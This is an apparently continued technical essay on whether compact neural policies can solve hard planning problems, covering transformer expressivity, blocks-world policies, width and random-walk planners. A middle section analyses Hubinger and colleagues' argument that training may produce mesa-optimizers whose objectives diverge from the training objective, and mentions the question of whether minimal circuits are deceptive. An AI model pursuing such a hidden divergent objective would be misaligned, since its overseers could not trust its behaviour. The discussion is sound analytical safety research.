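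The model is again in AC⁰, because checking a given assignment takes only a few layers of gates. But computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, and so is the yes-or-no version of computing the optimal Q-function. Feng and Zhong conclude that feedforward networks with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and logarithmic precision cannot represent either function if TC⁰ ≠ NP.

This assumption is weaker than the assumption that NP is not in P/poly, which the theorem against compact policies requires. Under that stronger assumption, a polynomial number of layers would not help either, because choosing the first action correctly requires deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

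In Feng and Zhong's second construction, the optimal policy is easier to compute than the Q-function. The state contains a circuit and a list of the gate values computed so far. Each action computes one gate, and the agent earns a reward when the output gate has value 1. The optimal policy is in AC⁰, since it only has to pick a gate whose inputs have been computed. The Q-function is P-complete, because its values give the circuit's output before the agent has computed any gates. Constant-depth networks therefore cannot represent the Q-function unless TC⁰ = P. The circuit task with a commitment differs only in that the agent must know the output before it starts.

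Feng and Zhong suggest a possible hierarchy in which the model is easiest to represent, then the policy, then the Q-function. If there are only polynomially many actions, a policy can compute the Q-value of each and choose the best. This adds little depth, so the policy is not much harder to represent than the Q-function. An agent with a simple model must still compute an action from it, and in the 3SAT example that computation is the hard part.

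### Wider and deeper passes

Padding a transformer's input with blank tokens gives the network extra positions for intermediate results without adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰. Their model slightly idealizes attention by having each position attend only to its best matches. With *n*ᵏ blank tokens, each can represent one choice of *k* input positions. The network checks all these choices in parallel, then uses attention to count how many pass.

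*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also shows that constant-depth transformers with pause tokens can express all of TC⁰, by simulating circuits directly. Some tokens represent gates, others represent the connections into them, and attention averages each gate's inputs.

With padding, the network can check every plan up to a fixed length. Checking a given STRIPS plan takes only constant depth, even if the plan is long. The value of an atom at any step depends only on the last earlier action that added or deleted it, so the network can check all the preconditions at once. With 100 actions, there are a million three-step plans but 10²⁰ ten-step plans. One pass can therefore cover a short horizon, but the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon's length.

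A looped transformer, as *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines it, applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights. Suppose the input lists every state and every possible move, and the question is whether some sequence of moves leads from one given state to another. Researchers believe this problem is outside TC⁰. A looped network can solve it by checking, for each pair of states, whether some intermediate state connects two shorter paths it has already found. The path length it covers doubles with each loop, so ten loops are enough for 1,024 states. But a planning problem with *n* atoms can have 2ⁿ states, too many to list in the input.

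Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with polynomial padding, networks that loop a number of times proportional to (log *n*)ᵈ solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, for *d* ≥ 1. These are the problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Such networks still cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits unless NC = P.

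### Writing out intermediate tokens

A transformer can also generate a chain of thought, a series of tokens that it reads back before it answers. Each token requires another pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a result that a fixed-depth transformer with ℓ generated tokens can simulate a circuit of size ℓ. In the circuit task above, the network could write down the gate values one at a time and then make the right commitment.

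With polynomially many generated tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, according to a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes. The known results for networks with logarithmic precision are:

| Computation before the answer | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| One pass, fixed number of layers | none outside TC⁰ |
| One pass with polynomial padding | exactly TC⁰ |
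| Polynomial padding and (log *n*)ᵈ loops, for a fixed *d* ≥ 1 | exactly TCᵈ |
| Polynomially many generated tokens | exactly P |

Transformers can also reach P without generating tokens. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* also reports that looped transformers can simulate a chain of thought if they have extra positions to store the intermediate results. Generating tokens and looping both give the network time to compute before it commits to an action. Harmless actions in the environment can serve the same purpose. In Feng and Zhong's circuit problem, a constant-depth policy completes a long computation because the state stores every result.

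None of this makes NP-hard problems easy. Each token takes polynomial time to generate, so a transformer with fixed weights that solved every 3SAT instance using polynomially many tokens would prove that P = NP. Even if the weights differ for each input size, a network that writes polynomially many tokens before each action is still a compact policy, so the theorem against compact policies applies to it. Exponentially many tokens would be enough for general planning, but the policy would no longer be compact.

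## Would a policy that searches internally escape the limit?

The theorem against compact policies seems to support the prediction that training on hard enough tasks will turn networks into planners. If no compact reactive policy can solve every instance of certain planning problems, the argument goes, then a network that handles hard planning tasks must search internally, generating possible action sequences and comparing them before it chooses an action.

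The theorem covers policies whether or not they search, so searching internally is not enough to escape the limit. A better argument for internal search starts from the trade-off between how much a policy stores and how long it runs.

### What Hubinger and colleagues claimed

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that training can produce networks that search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, so it is not an optimizer. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They worry that its objective may differ from the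 one used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for red things.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use chess, Go and shogi as their main examples. The best programs for these games combined trained networks with a hand-written tree search, which explores possible continuations. They write that such tasks are "arguably" only solvable in this way, and that if a plain network could be trained to play chess well, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". A footnote adds the condition "assuming reasonable computational constraints", after a reader of the online version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, pointed out that a network with enough time and memory could store the best move for every position.

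So the claim about chess is hedged and does not rest on complexity classes. Hubinger and colleagues also describe cases that favour networks without search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. They also expect that when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, training will do most of the optimization and leave the network with well-tuned heuristics.

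### A model of varied tasks

Their first argument for search is that it copes well with variety. Training has to find heuristics that work in every situation, while a search only has to find a good action for the situation at hand. They express this in a simple model. Suppose an environment has *N* different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Producing a network that can supply *x* bits of its own on each instance costs *f*(*x*) of these bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the instances. Each instance then receives

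(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this as large as possible.

To see how the model behaves, take *P* = 10,000 and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *x*².

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits per instance | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search adds almost nothing, but with a thousand it supplies everything.

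However, the model does not count running time, which matters a great deal for hard problems. A footnote does say that the network's computing power limits *x*. A blind search supplies *x* bits by picking the best of 2ˣ candidates, so 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ candidates. A network that can compare a billion candidates gets only about 30 bits, which lowers the total in the last row from 100 to 39.

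Readers of Hubinger and colleagues' online version questioned two other assumptions. One noted that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with the same policy, so different tasks need not require completely different policies. Another doubted that the difficulty of producing a good optimizer is independent of the environment, since the optimizer has to contain knowledge about it. For example, many NP-hard problems become easy if they have a particular structure, but only for a method that exploits that structure. A reply conceded that the difficulty is at best roughly independent of the environment.

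### The theorem applies to search too

Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. The theorem against compact policies concerns only a policy's size, its evaluation time and the actions it returns. Its proof makes no assumption about how the policy chooses those actions. If a compact policy were complete for all the 3SAT structures, NP would be in P/poly, whether or not the policy searches internally.

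The theorem gives search no advantage when computation per action is equal. If it implies that a network without search must fail, it implies the same for a network of the same size that searches for the same time. Search can escape the limit only by taking more than polynomial time, in which case the policy is no longer compact.

A large circuit can also perform a search. The enormous circuit that handles the 3SAT structures checks all assignments in parallel, so it generates and tests candidates even though it contains no loop.

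A task can require a lot of computation without requiring search. In the circuit task that seems too deep for a fixed-depth network, the policy must evaluate a circuit before it answers "yes" or "no". This can take many sequential steps, but each step computes only one value, with no alternatives to compare.

It can be hard to tell which computations count as search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and a later post, *Searching for Search*, reaches a similar conclusion about "search". There seem to be many more search algorithms than the usual examples suggest. A prediction that training will produce search is difficult to test without a narrower definition.

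### Large and fast or small and slow

Jonsson and Backstrom proved that complete policies exist for every planning structure and goal if either the size limit or the time limit is dropped. They describe one policy for each case.

The large, fast policy is a decision tree. It stores the first action of a shortest plan for every state from which the goal is reachable. Each level of the tree tests one atom, so with *n* atoms the policy finds the action after *n* tests, but the tree has 2ⁿ leaves.

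The small, slow policy is a planner. In each state, it looks for a shortest plan and returns only the first action. By trying every halfway state, as described earlier, it can do this in polynomial memory without writing down the plan, which may be exponentially long. The planner takes the planning structure and the goal as inputs, so one program of constant size works for all problems. But it may take exponential time to choose each action.

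Both policies also detect immediately when the goal is unreachable. Jonsson and colleagues note that Baral and Tran independently found similar constructions around the same time.

If the tree and the planner break ties between equally short plans in the same way, they choose the same action in every state. An observer who saw only their actions would have to time them to tell which one was searching.

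### A comparison for 50 atoms

Suppose a planning structure has 50 atoms and 100 actions, and a computer performs a billion steps per second. Seven bits are enough to encode an action or a report that the goal holds or is unreachable. The table adds a third policy, an ordinary search that marks each state it visits to avoid exploring it again.

| Policy | Memory | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 985 terabytes, stored in advance | 50 steps, or 50 nanoseconds |
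| Search that marks visited states | at least 141 terabytes while running | up to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 3.6 years |
| Planner that tries halfway states | about 1 kilobyte while running | up to about 10⁷⁶⁸ steps |

The tree has 2⁵⁰ leaves of seven bits each. The ordinary search needs at least one bit to mark each state, and it may have to try 100 actions in each of the 2⁵⁰ states. The halfway method has at most 50 tests open at a time, and each stores three 50-bit states. But at each of the 50 levels it may try 2⁵⁰ halfway states and run two further tests for each, which gives (2 × 2⁵⁰)⁵⁰ = 2²⁵⁵⁰ tests.

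Filling in the tree by working backwards from the goal through every state and action takes about 10¹⁷ steps, roughly as many as one worst-case run of the ordinary search. Once the tree is filled in, choosing each action takes 50 nanoseconds.

The comparison changes if the search has to fit into a single pass of a feedforward network. A program can repeat instructions in a loop, but a loop-free circuit needs separate gates for every step. Unrolling the ordinary search would take at least 10¹⁷ gates. Lupanov's upper bound on circuit size implies that any function of 50 bits can be computed with not much more than 2⁵⁰/50 gates per output bit, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ gates for all seven bits of the action. So if a circuit has to cover every state, storing the answers takes fewer gates than finding them by exhaustive search.

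Hubinger and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they call speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes a possible exception. If one combines enough different tasks into a single task, the smallest circuit may have to search for a model that suits each of them. But it would be searching over ways of solving a task rather than over action sequences.

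Recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, and language models that write out intermediate tokens can use the same weights many times. These networks can be small and slow, like the planner. Hubinger and colleagues expect the ability to save intermediate results to make learned search more likely.

### What extra running time buys

Few tasks need a search through every state. A short program can try all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. This finds a shortest plan, so taking that plan's first action and then searching again from the new state gives a complete policy if there is no time limit.

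Suppose ten actions apply in each state and the program can test a billion action sequences per second. It finds every plan of up to nine steps in a little over a second. In a day it gets to 13 steps, and in a year to 16. Each additional step multiplies the search time by ten, but the program stays the same size and needs no further training.

Extra time does not improve a fixed table. If each entry consists of a 50-bit state and a seven-bit action, a megabyte holds about 140,000 entries, or one in eight billion of the possible states. A search program could easily fit in the same megabyte and would handle every state within nine steps of the goal in about a second.

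Search still has one advantage, which is that a small program can solve more instances as its running time grows. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, makes a similar comparison for chess. It calls a system a direct optimizer if it works out an answer for each new situation, and an amortized optimizer if it has learned a mapping from situations to answers. With enough computation, a tree search needs only the rules of chess, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

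However, a table is the weakest alternative to search. The rule for spelling "fruitcake" covers an enormous number of arrangements without storing any of them or comparing plans.

### Does training favour short programs?

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a very short description of a complicated policy. Their example is a network that has to produce a path through a long maze. It could store every turn or contain a general method for finding paths. If training favours the shorter description, it might produce a network that solves all mazes even though it was trained on only one.

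Suppose a path-finding program takes up one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, and each turn in a maze is a choice between left and right, so storing it takes one bit. The program is shorter than the stored route if the maze has more than 8,000 turns. If each maze has 200 turns, the program is shorter than the stored routes once there are more than 40 mazes.

But finding a path through a maze is easy. The network's input shows the whole maze, and a search needs to visit each square only once, so the running time grows no faster than the size of the maze. By contrast, a planning structure with 50 atoms has a short description but about 10¹⁵ states. The maze example therefore supports learned search for problems where search takes little computation, and the theorem against compact policies does not apply to those problems.

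For hard planning problems, a planner of constant size is the extreme case of a short description. Combined with a description of any problem's structure and goal, it gives a complete policy for that problem. A training method that looked for the shortest program, no matter how slowly it ran, might well find something like this planner. Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network whose running time per pass is already fixed, so a preference for simple solutions can favour a search only if the search finishes in the available time.

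Hubinger and colleagues themselves list several reasons why training might not produce search:

- A penalty on running time favours computing heuristics in advance over searching when the network runs.
- Gradient descent improves a network in small steps. It may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.
- Evolution had to describe brains through DNA, which favours compact descriptions. Deep learning sets each weight directly, so it lacks this pressure.

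*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* adds that powerful search inside a network is quite difficult because the forward pass has a fixed length, with no recurrence or support for branching computations. The post presents this as uncertain and notes that future architectures may change it.

### Learned shortcuts

Heuristics may also be better than the argument about chess assumes. In the discussion of the Hubinger and colleagues post, one commenter suggested that a very large collection of learned heuristics could play chess well without any search. The example was AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and combines a network with tree search. Someone replied that without the tree search, AlphaZero plays chess at around International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman. They added that nobody knew how much searching the network itself was doing, so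 even this example does not clearly show how well heuristics play without search.

Another commenter proposed a game that seems to leave no room for heuristics. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string. After each turn, SHA-256, a function whose output is very hard to predict, turns the string into a new one. The first player wins if the string starts with a 1 in binary after ten turns.

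If the game always starts with an empty string, a player must choose in only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 positions, so a small table is enough. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts with a random string. A table would then need entries for every possible starting string, while a search has to apply SHA-256 at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 times. Search is clearly better here, but a small circuit can easily carry it out. The game shows that search works better than heuristics on some tasks, but not that search can solve tasks that no compact policy can.

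### Combining stored knowledge with search

Designers rarely have to choose between a pure search and a pure table. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes how programs such as AlphaGo combine the two. A learned policy suggests promising actions for the search to try first. A learned value function estimates how good a position is, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

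If a learned policy narrows the ten applicable actions at each step to two, a search of a billion sequences can reach 29 steps instead of nine, but the policy may discard the right action. If there is only one plan, and the policy keeps the right action 99 percent of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, a 29-step plan remains in the search with a probability of about 75 percent.

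Storing exact answers can speed up a search without adding errors. Suppose that ten actions also lead into each state, and that the policy has a table of the best action for every state within eight steps of the goal. The table takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. From a state 16 steps away, the policy only has to search eight steps ahead to reach a stored state, which takes about a tenth of a second. Without the table, the search would take about four months.

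This roughly halves the number of steps to search, but it doesn't stop the exponential growth. For 24-step plans, the table takes about eight terabytes and each search lasts almost 19 minutes. If both the stored part and the search stay within polynomial limits, the combination is a compact policy, and the theorem applies to it too. To cover long plans with little memory and time, the stored knowledge has to apply to many states at once, as the fruitcake rule does. Whether such knowledge exists depends on the planning problem.

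## Which planning problems have small policies?

In the blocks world, a small policy can reach the goal from every state. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard in the usual version, where a robot moves one uncovered block at a time and the table has room for all the blocks. But a simple rule that uses only the current arrangement and the goal solves every problem in at most twice the minimum number of moves.

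### Unstacking and rebuilding

Suppose the goal gives every block a place. If it leaves some places open, Gupta and Nau's method fills them in quickly without making the shortest plan any longer. A block is settled if it and all the blocks beneath it are where the goal requires, and misplaced otherwise. A reactive policy then needs two rules:

1. If an uncovered, misplaced block is not on the table, move it to the table.
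2. If there is no such block, take a misplaced block that belongs on a settled block and put it there.

This policy never gets stuck. Everything above a misplaced block is also misplaced, so if any misplaced block is off the table, the top block of its pile is misplaced and uncovered, and rule 1 applies. When rule 1 no longer applies, every misplaced block is on the table with nothing on it. The lowest misplaced block in any unfinished goal stack must then belong on a settled block, because if it belonged on the table, it would already be settled. Nothing is on that settled block, since every block off the table is now where it should be, so rule 2 applies.

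The policy never moves a settled block, and it moves a misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its final place. With *m* misplaced blocks, it makes at most 2*m* moves. Any plan needs at least *m* moves, because nothing beneath a block can change until that block moves. The policy therefore makes at most twice the minimum number of moves.

This policy also has a small circuit. For a fixed goal, one AND gate per block checks whether the block is on the right support and that support is settled. Choosing a block and outputting the move takes a number of gates proportional to *n*² for *n* blocks. Bylander's encoding has *n*² + *n* atoms, so the circuit grows no faster than the description of the state.

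### Five blocks

One of Gupta and Nau's examples has five blocks. At the start, A is on B, B is on C, and D is on E, with C and E on the table. In the goal, A is on E, E is on B, and D is on C, with B and C on the table. Only C starts in its final position.

| Move | Unstack, then build | A shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to the table | A to the table |
| 2 | B to the table | B to the table |
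| 3 | D to the table | D onto C |
| 4 | D onto C | E onto B |
| 5 | E onto B | A onto E |
| 6 | A onto E | |

Four blocks are misplaced, so the proof guarantees at most eight moves, and the policy takes six. Four moves are not enough, because each misplaced block would have to go straight to its final place. Only A and D can move at the start, but A belongs on E, which is under D, and D belongs on C, which is under A and B.

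Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. A is in a second deadlock by itself, because it is above B now and must end up above B, but B has to move in between. Moving A to the table breaks both deadlocks. If the robot moves D to the table first, it still has to move A twice, and the plan takes at least six moves.

A shortest plan makes one move for each misplaced block, plus the smallest number of extra moves that breaks all the deadlocks. Choosing those extra moves is hard when many deadlocks overlap. Gupta and Nau prove this with the feedback arc set problem, in which the goal is to delete the fewest arrows from a network so that no cycles remain. They turn each network into a blocks-world problem in which breaking deadlocks corresponds to deleting arrows. If there are no deadlocks, a simple rule that moves blocks directly to their final places whenever possible finds a shortest plan.

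### The price of shortest plans

Selman (1994) proved in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* that, unless NP is in P/poly, compact policies cannot always follow shortest plans in the blocks world. In Jonsson and Backstrom's restatement of the theorem, some goals have no small, fast policy that produces the shortest sequence of moves.

An optimal policy that receives the goal along with the state produces a shortest plan when run until the goal holds. The run is short because such a plan has at most two moves per block, and counting the moves shows whether a plan of at most *k* moves exists. That question is NP-complete, so the policy would serve as advice for solving it. Selman's result is stronger because it applies even if each goal has its own policy.

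If NP is not in P/poly, accepting up to twice the minimum number of moves reduces the policy from more than polynomial size to about *n*² gates. The extra moves are usually fewer than the bound allows. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, tested several near-optimal methods on large random problems. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second, and the plans were on average well under twice the shortest length.

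Gupta and Nau report that when the table in the blocks world has room for only a few stacks, finding some plan is still easy and finding a shortest one is still NP-hard. If the blocks also differ in size and a larger block may not rest on a smaller one, some problems have only exponentially long plans, as in the Towers of Hanoi.

### A measure of progress

Jonsson and Backstrom show that a compact complete policy exists whenever shortest plans can be found in polynomial time. The policy is the small planner described earlier, which takes the first action of a shortest plan in each state. It is compact in this case because it is fast as well as small.

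This covers the planning problems in which every action has at most one precondition and the number of goals is fixed, since Bylander found that shortest plans are easy there. Bylander also describes a class found by Bäckström and Klein, in which planning takes polynomial time under three conditions:

- Each action changes only one variable.
- No two actions have the same effect.
- The actions never require different values of a variable that they leave unchanged.

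If two actions may have the same effect, a planner can still find a plan in polynomial time, but not always a shortest one.

The general condition then no longer applies, because a policy built from a planner that returns longer plans can loop forever. The policy in Jonsson and Backstrom's example keeps switching *q* on and off. A robot that stored and followed the first plan would reach the goal, but the policy uses only the plan's first action before running the planner again.

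The blocks-world policy also produces plans that are longer than necessary, but it cannot loop, because every move lowers a score. The score is two points for each misplaced block that is off the table and one point for each misplaced block that is on the table. In the five-block example, the score falls from 7 to 0 in six moves rather than seven, because B is no longer misplaced once it is moved to the table, so that move removes two points.

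Suppose a small circuit computes a whole number for each state from which the goal is reachable and marks all other states as dead ends. If some action lowers the number in every such state until the goal holds, a policy can reach the goal by trying each action and taking the one that leads to the state with the lowest number. The distance to the goal is one such number, but it may be hard to compute even when a cruder one is easy.

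The converse holds for policies whose runs have polynomial length. A small circuit can simulate the run from a given state and count its steps, and this count falls by one with each action. So a problem has a compact complete policy with polynomial-length runs if and only if a small circuit can compute a measure of progress for it.

Jonsson and Backstrom asked whether compact complete policies exist whenever a planner can find some plan in polynomial time but not a shortest one. Such policies exist for the blocks world, but Jonsson and colleagues still listed the general question as open in 2000.

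A planning problem that can be solved in polynomial time has a small policy if the policy may use a polynomial amount of memory. The policy can store the first plan and follow it, and the plan fits in memory because the planner writes it out in polynomial time.

A proof, without further assumptions, that the answer is no for memoryless policies would also prove that NP is not in P/poly, so it is at least as hard to find. If a planner can write out some plan in polynomial time, that plan has polynomial length, and so does the shortest plan. Deciding whether a plan of at most *k* steps exists is therefore in NP. If NP were in P/poly, small circuits could compute the distance to the goal, and a policy could use that distance to measure progress.

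### Width

The blocks-world rule came from people who understood the domain. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) looked for a property of the actions themselves that guarantees a small policy. Their measure, width, is the number of facts a planner must keep true while it works on something else.

Their planner starts from a goal with a single atom and works backwards. It picks an action that achieves the atom and then achieves that action's preconditions one at a time, in a fixed order. Suppose the goal is for block B to be clear, A is on B, and the robot uses a hand that holds one block. The planner uses this rule:

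1. Check that A is on B.
2. Clear A, by applying the same rule to any block on top of it.
3. Empty the hand, without putting anything on A.
4. Lift A off B.

In step 3, the planner must protect the fact that A is clear. It doesn't have to protect anything in step 2, because the shortest way to clear A never moves A. The rule therefore has width 1, no matter how many blocks are in the pile.

A problem with *N* atoms and width *k* has at most about *N*^(*k* + 1) combinations of an atom to achieve and a set of atoms to protect. Mao and colleagues show that the planner's running time grows in proportion to this number, apart from polynomial factors for listing the actions and the possible orders of their preconditions. A problem with 100 atoms and width 1 has at most about 10,000 combinations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ states.

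Their definition also requires that any shortest plan for the first few preconditions can be extended to a shortest plan for the next. The planner therefore finds shortest plans, which satisfies Jonsson and Backstrom's condition, so a compact complete policy exists. Mao and colleagues report that the blocks world and Logistics, a test domain about delivering packages, have constant width regardless of the number of objects.

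This is consistent with Gupta and Nau's result, because it concerns goals with one atom, such as clearing a particular block. A goal that fixes the whole arrangement has many atoms. If such goals also had constant width, the planner would find shortest plans for them in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. A policy for whole arrangements has to allow plans longer than the shortest, as the unstack-then-build policy does.

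Mao and colleagues based their measure on earlier work by Chen and Giménez and by Lipovetzky and Geffner, who defined width for planners that search forwards. One such planner, IW(*k*), explores states in order of distance from the start and keeps only those that contain a new combination of at most *k* atoms. Mao and colleagues prove that IW(*k* + 1) solves every problem of width *k* by their measure. In Bylander's encoding, nine blocks have 90 atoms, which give 4,095 combinations of one or two atoms. IW(2) therefore keeps at most 4,095 of the more than 4.5 million possible arrangements.

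Both planners still do a small search. Mao and colleagues show how to build the backward search into a network, so the network is also an example of a compact policy that searches internally. If the width is constant, the network only needs to store features for groups of objects up to a fixed size, but it may need more layers as the number of objects grows. For example, to clear a block at the bottom of a pile, the network has to find the block at the top. If each layer passes information only between touching blocks, finding the top block takes about as many layers as the pile has blocks.

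A network can be smaller, and sometimes have constant depth, if it can tell directly which rule to apply instead of trying them all. Mao and colleagues note that there is no automatic way to construct such a rule selector, so it has to come from human knowledge or from training. They also suggest that no network of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze and cannot pull them back.

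### One network for every size

The definition of a compact policy allows a separate circuit for each number of blocks. Researchers who train networks for planning usually want a general policy, a single policy for all problems in a domain, however many objects they contain, so its size is constant.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, use a relational graph neural network, which computes a measure of progress as follows:

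1. Each object gets a vector of numbers, all zero at first.
2. Each true atom, such as "A is on B", combines the vectors of its objects and sends a message back to each of them. Goals enter as extra atoms, such as "A should be on B".
3. Each object combines the messages it receives and updates its vector. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of layers.
4. The network adds up all the vectors and converts the sum into a single number, the value of the state.

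The policy moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest value. Atoms of the same type share weights, so a network trained on five blocks can also run on fifty.

However, this kind of network cannot detect some differences between states. Suppose six objects are linked in one ring in one state and in two rings of three in another. In both states, every object has two neighbours, so all objects receive the same messages and end up with the same vector. The network therefore assigns both states the same value, whatever its weights.

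These networks can express only properties expressible in C₂, which is first-order logic with two variables and counting. Logistics requires more than C₂ because checking whether a package is in a truck that has reached the package's destination involves relating three objects: the package, the truck and the place. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that the limit can also depend on the encoding. These networks can learn to steer an agent through a grid with obstacles if each cell is an object, but not if the atoms describe positions by separate row and column coordinates.

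Networks that store a vector for every group of three objects avoid the problem, but they use a lot of memory and computation. With 100 objects, they need a million vectors and on the order of 100 million messages per layer. Ståhlberg and colleagues store vectors only for pairs, which takes 10,000. They leave the network unchanged and rewrite its input so that every atom refers to pairs of objects. They also add "triangle" atoms that connect the pairs (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*) and (*a*, *c*). The version with triangles that needs the least computation includes a triangle only if *a* and *b* appear together in some atom and *b* and *c* do too.

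In the experiments, this version solved more test problems than the plain network and produced better plans. It also did better than Edge Transformers, a more expressive architecture that considers all triangles, so greater expressive power does not guarantee that a network learns a better policy.

In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. They required each policy to solve close to 100 percent of the larger problems, or else a logical explanation for why it failed. Some failures disappeared when they added input atoms for relationships that C₂ cannot express, such as whether a chain of links connects two objects.

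They also found that training for optimality sometimes produced policies that did not generalize, which they attribute to a conflict between optimality and generality in domains where optimal planning is NP-hard. In the blocks world, a network trained to predict the exact distance to the goal has to learn a function that probably has no small circuit. A network that only needs some measure of progress can learn a function as simple as the number of misplaced blocks.

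There is a proof that the unstack-then-build rule is complete at every problem size. High scores on larger test problems do not prove this for a policy, because tests can cover only a few of the states.

### Random walks

A policy that chooses actions at random can also be small. Jonsson and colleagues studied such policies for symmetric planning structures, in which the robot can undo every action with another one. Planning is still PSPACE-complete for these structures. The blocks world and the Towers of Hanoi are symmetric in suitable encodings, but the 3SAT structures are not, because no action there can unset a variable.

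The random-walk policy lists the states it can reach with one action and moves to one of them uniformly at random, stopping when the goal holds. Let *V* be the number of states and *E* the number of pairs of states that an action connects. A random walk that leaves a state with *d* neighbours returns to it after 2*E*/*d* steps on average. At each visit, it has a 1/*d* chance of taking the right step towards the goal, so it needs *d* visits on average. Each step of progress therefore takes at most about 2*E* steps. A path to the goal has fewer than *V* steps, so the policy reaches the goal in at most 2*VE* expected steps.

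With *n* atoms, there are 2ⁿ states and fewer than 2^(2*n* − 1) connected pairs, so the expected number of steps is less than 2^(3*n*). If the policy has not found the goal after 100 times that many steps, it can report that the goal is unreachable. If the goal is in fact reachable, the chance of this error is at most 1 percent. The policy needs a small amount of memory to count its steps. Without the counter, it is memoryless and still reaches every reachable goal with probability 1, but it walks forever if the goal is unreachable.

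The policy is compact because choosing each action takes little time and space. But for 50 atoms, the bound on the number of steps is 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. The theorem for randomized policies on the 3SAT structures does not apply because it relies on runs of polynomial length.

Jonsson and colleagues turned the policy into a planner called Stocplan and compared it with Graphplan, one of the fastest planners at the time. The comparison was not entirely fair, as they acknowledge. Graphplan always finds a shortest plan, which may be harder, but Stocplan works only on symmetric problems. They used four domains, and all the problems had solutions:

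| Domain | Result |
|---|---|
| Blocks world | Graphplan was clearly faster |
| Sliding tiles (3 × 3) | Graphplan was faster on short plans, but Stocplan was faster on the longest |
| Counter with exponentially long plans | Stocplan solved larger problems |
| Tunnel with a light in each section | Both slowed down as the tunnel grew, Stocplan more quickly |

Neither planner was consistently faster, and no single feature of a domain predicted how well Stocplan would do. It took longer to solve one of the tunnel problems than sliding-tile problems that had many more reachable states. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that the share of available actions that are good may matter most, but they did not test this.

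Their example domains fit the idea. The counter, a Gray-code version like the one described earlier, allows at most two actions in each state, one of which is right. A random walk from one end of a line of 2ⁿ states to the other takes (2ⁿ − 1)² steps on average. For ten atoms, that is about a million steps, compared with 1,023 for the shortest plan.

In the tunnel, the robot must turn on the innermost light and leave all the others off. It can walk through a section only if the light there is on. When the first *k* lights are on and the others are off, it can reach *k* + 1 switches, but only one of them lets it go deeper. In a tunnel with 20 sections, the shortest plan has only 39 steps, but the walk keeps undoing its progress.

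A short rule solves the tunnel problem without randomness. If the innermost light is off, the robot turns on the first light that is off. Once the innermost light is on, the robot finds the deepest other light that is on. If every light before that one is on, the robot can reach its switch and turns the light off. Otherwise, it turns on the first light that is off. This rule works from every state, and the circuit that computes it grows in proportion to the length of the tunnel.

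## Are typical instances hard?

If NP is not in P/poly, every compact policy for the 3SAT structures fails on some satisfiable formulas at infinitely many sizes. The theorem against compact policies does not establish how many formulas each policy fails on.

The number of formulas on which a compact policy fails must grow faster than any polynomial in formula size. Otherwise, a designer could store a satisfying assignment for each of those formulas in a table, and the policy and table together would still be compact and would never fail. The failures can still be a tiny share of all formulas. With 100 variables, a formula takes 8 million bits to encode, so there are 2^8,000,000 formulas. A policy that failed on 10¹⁸ of them would fail on fewer than one in 10^2,400,000.

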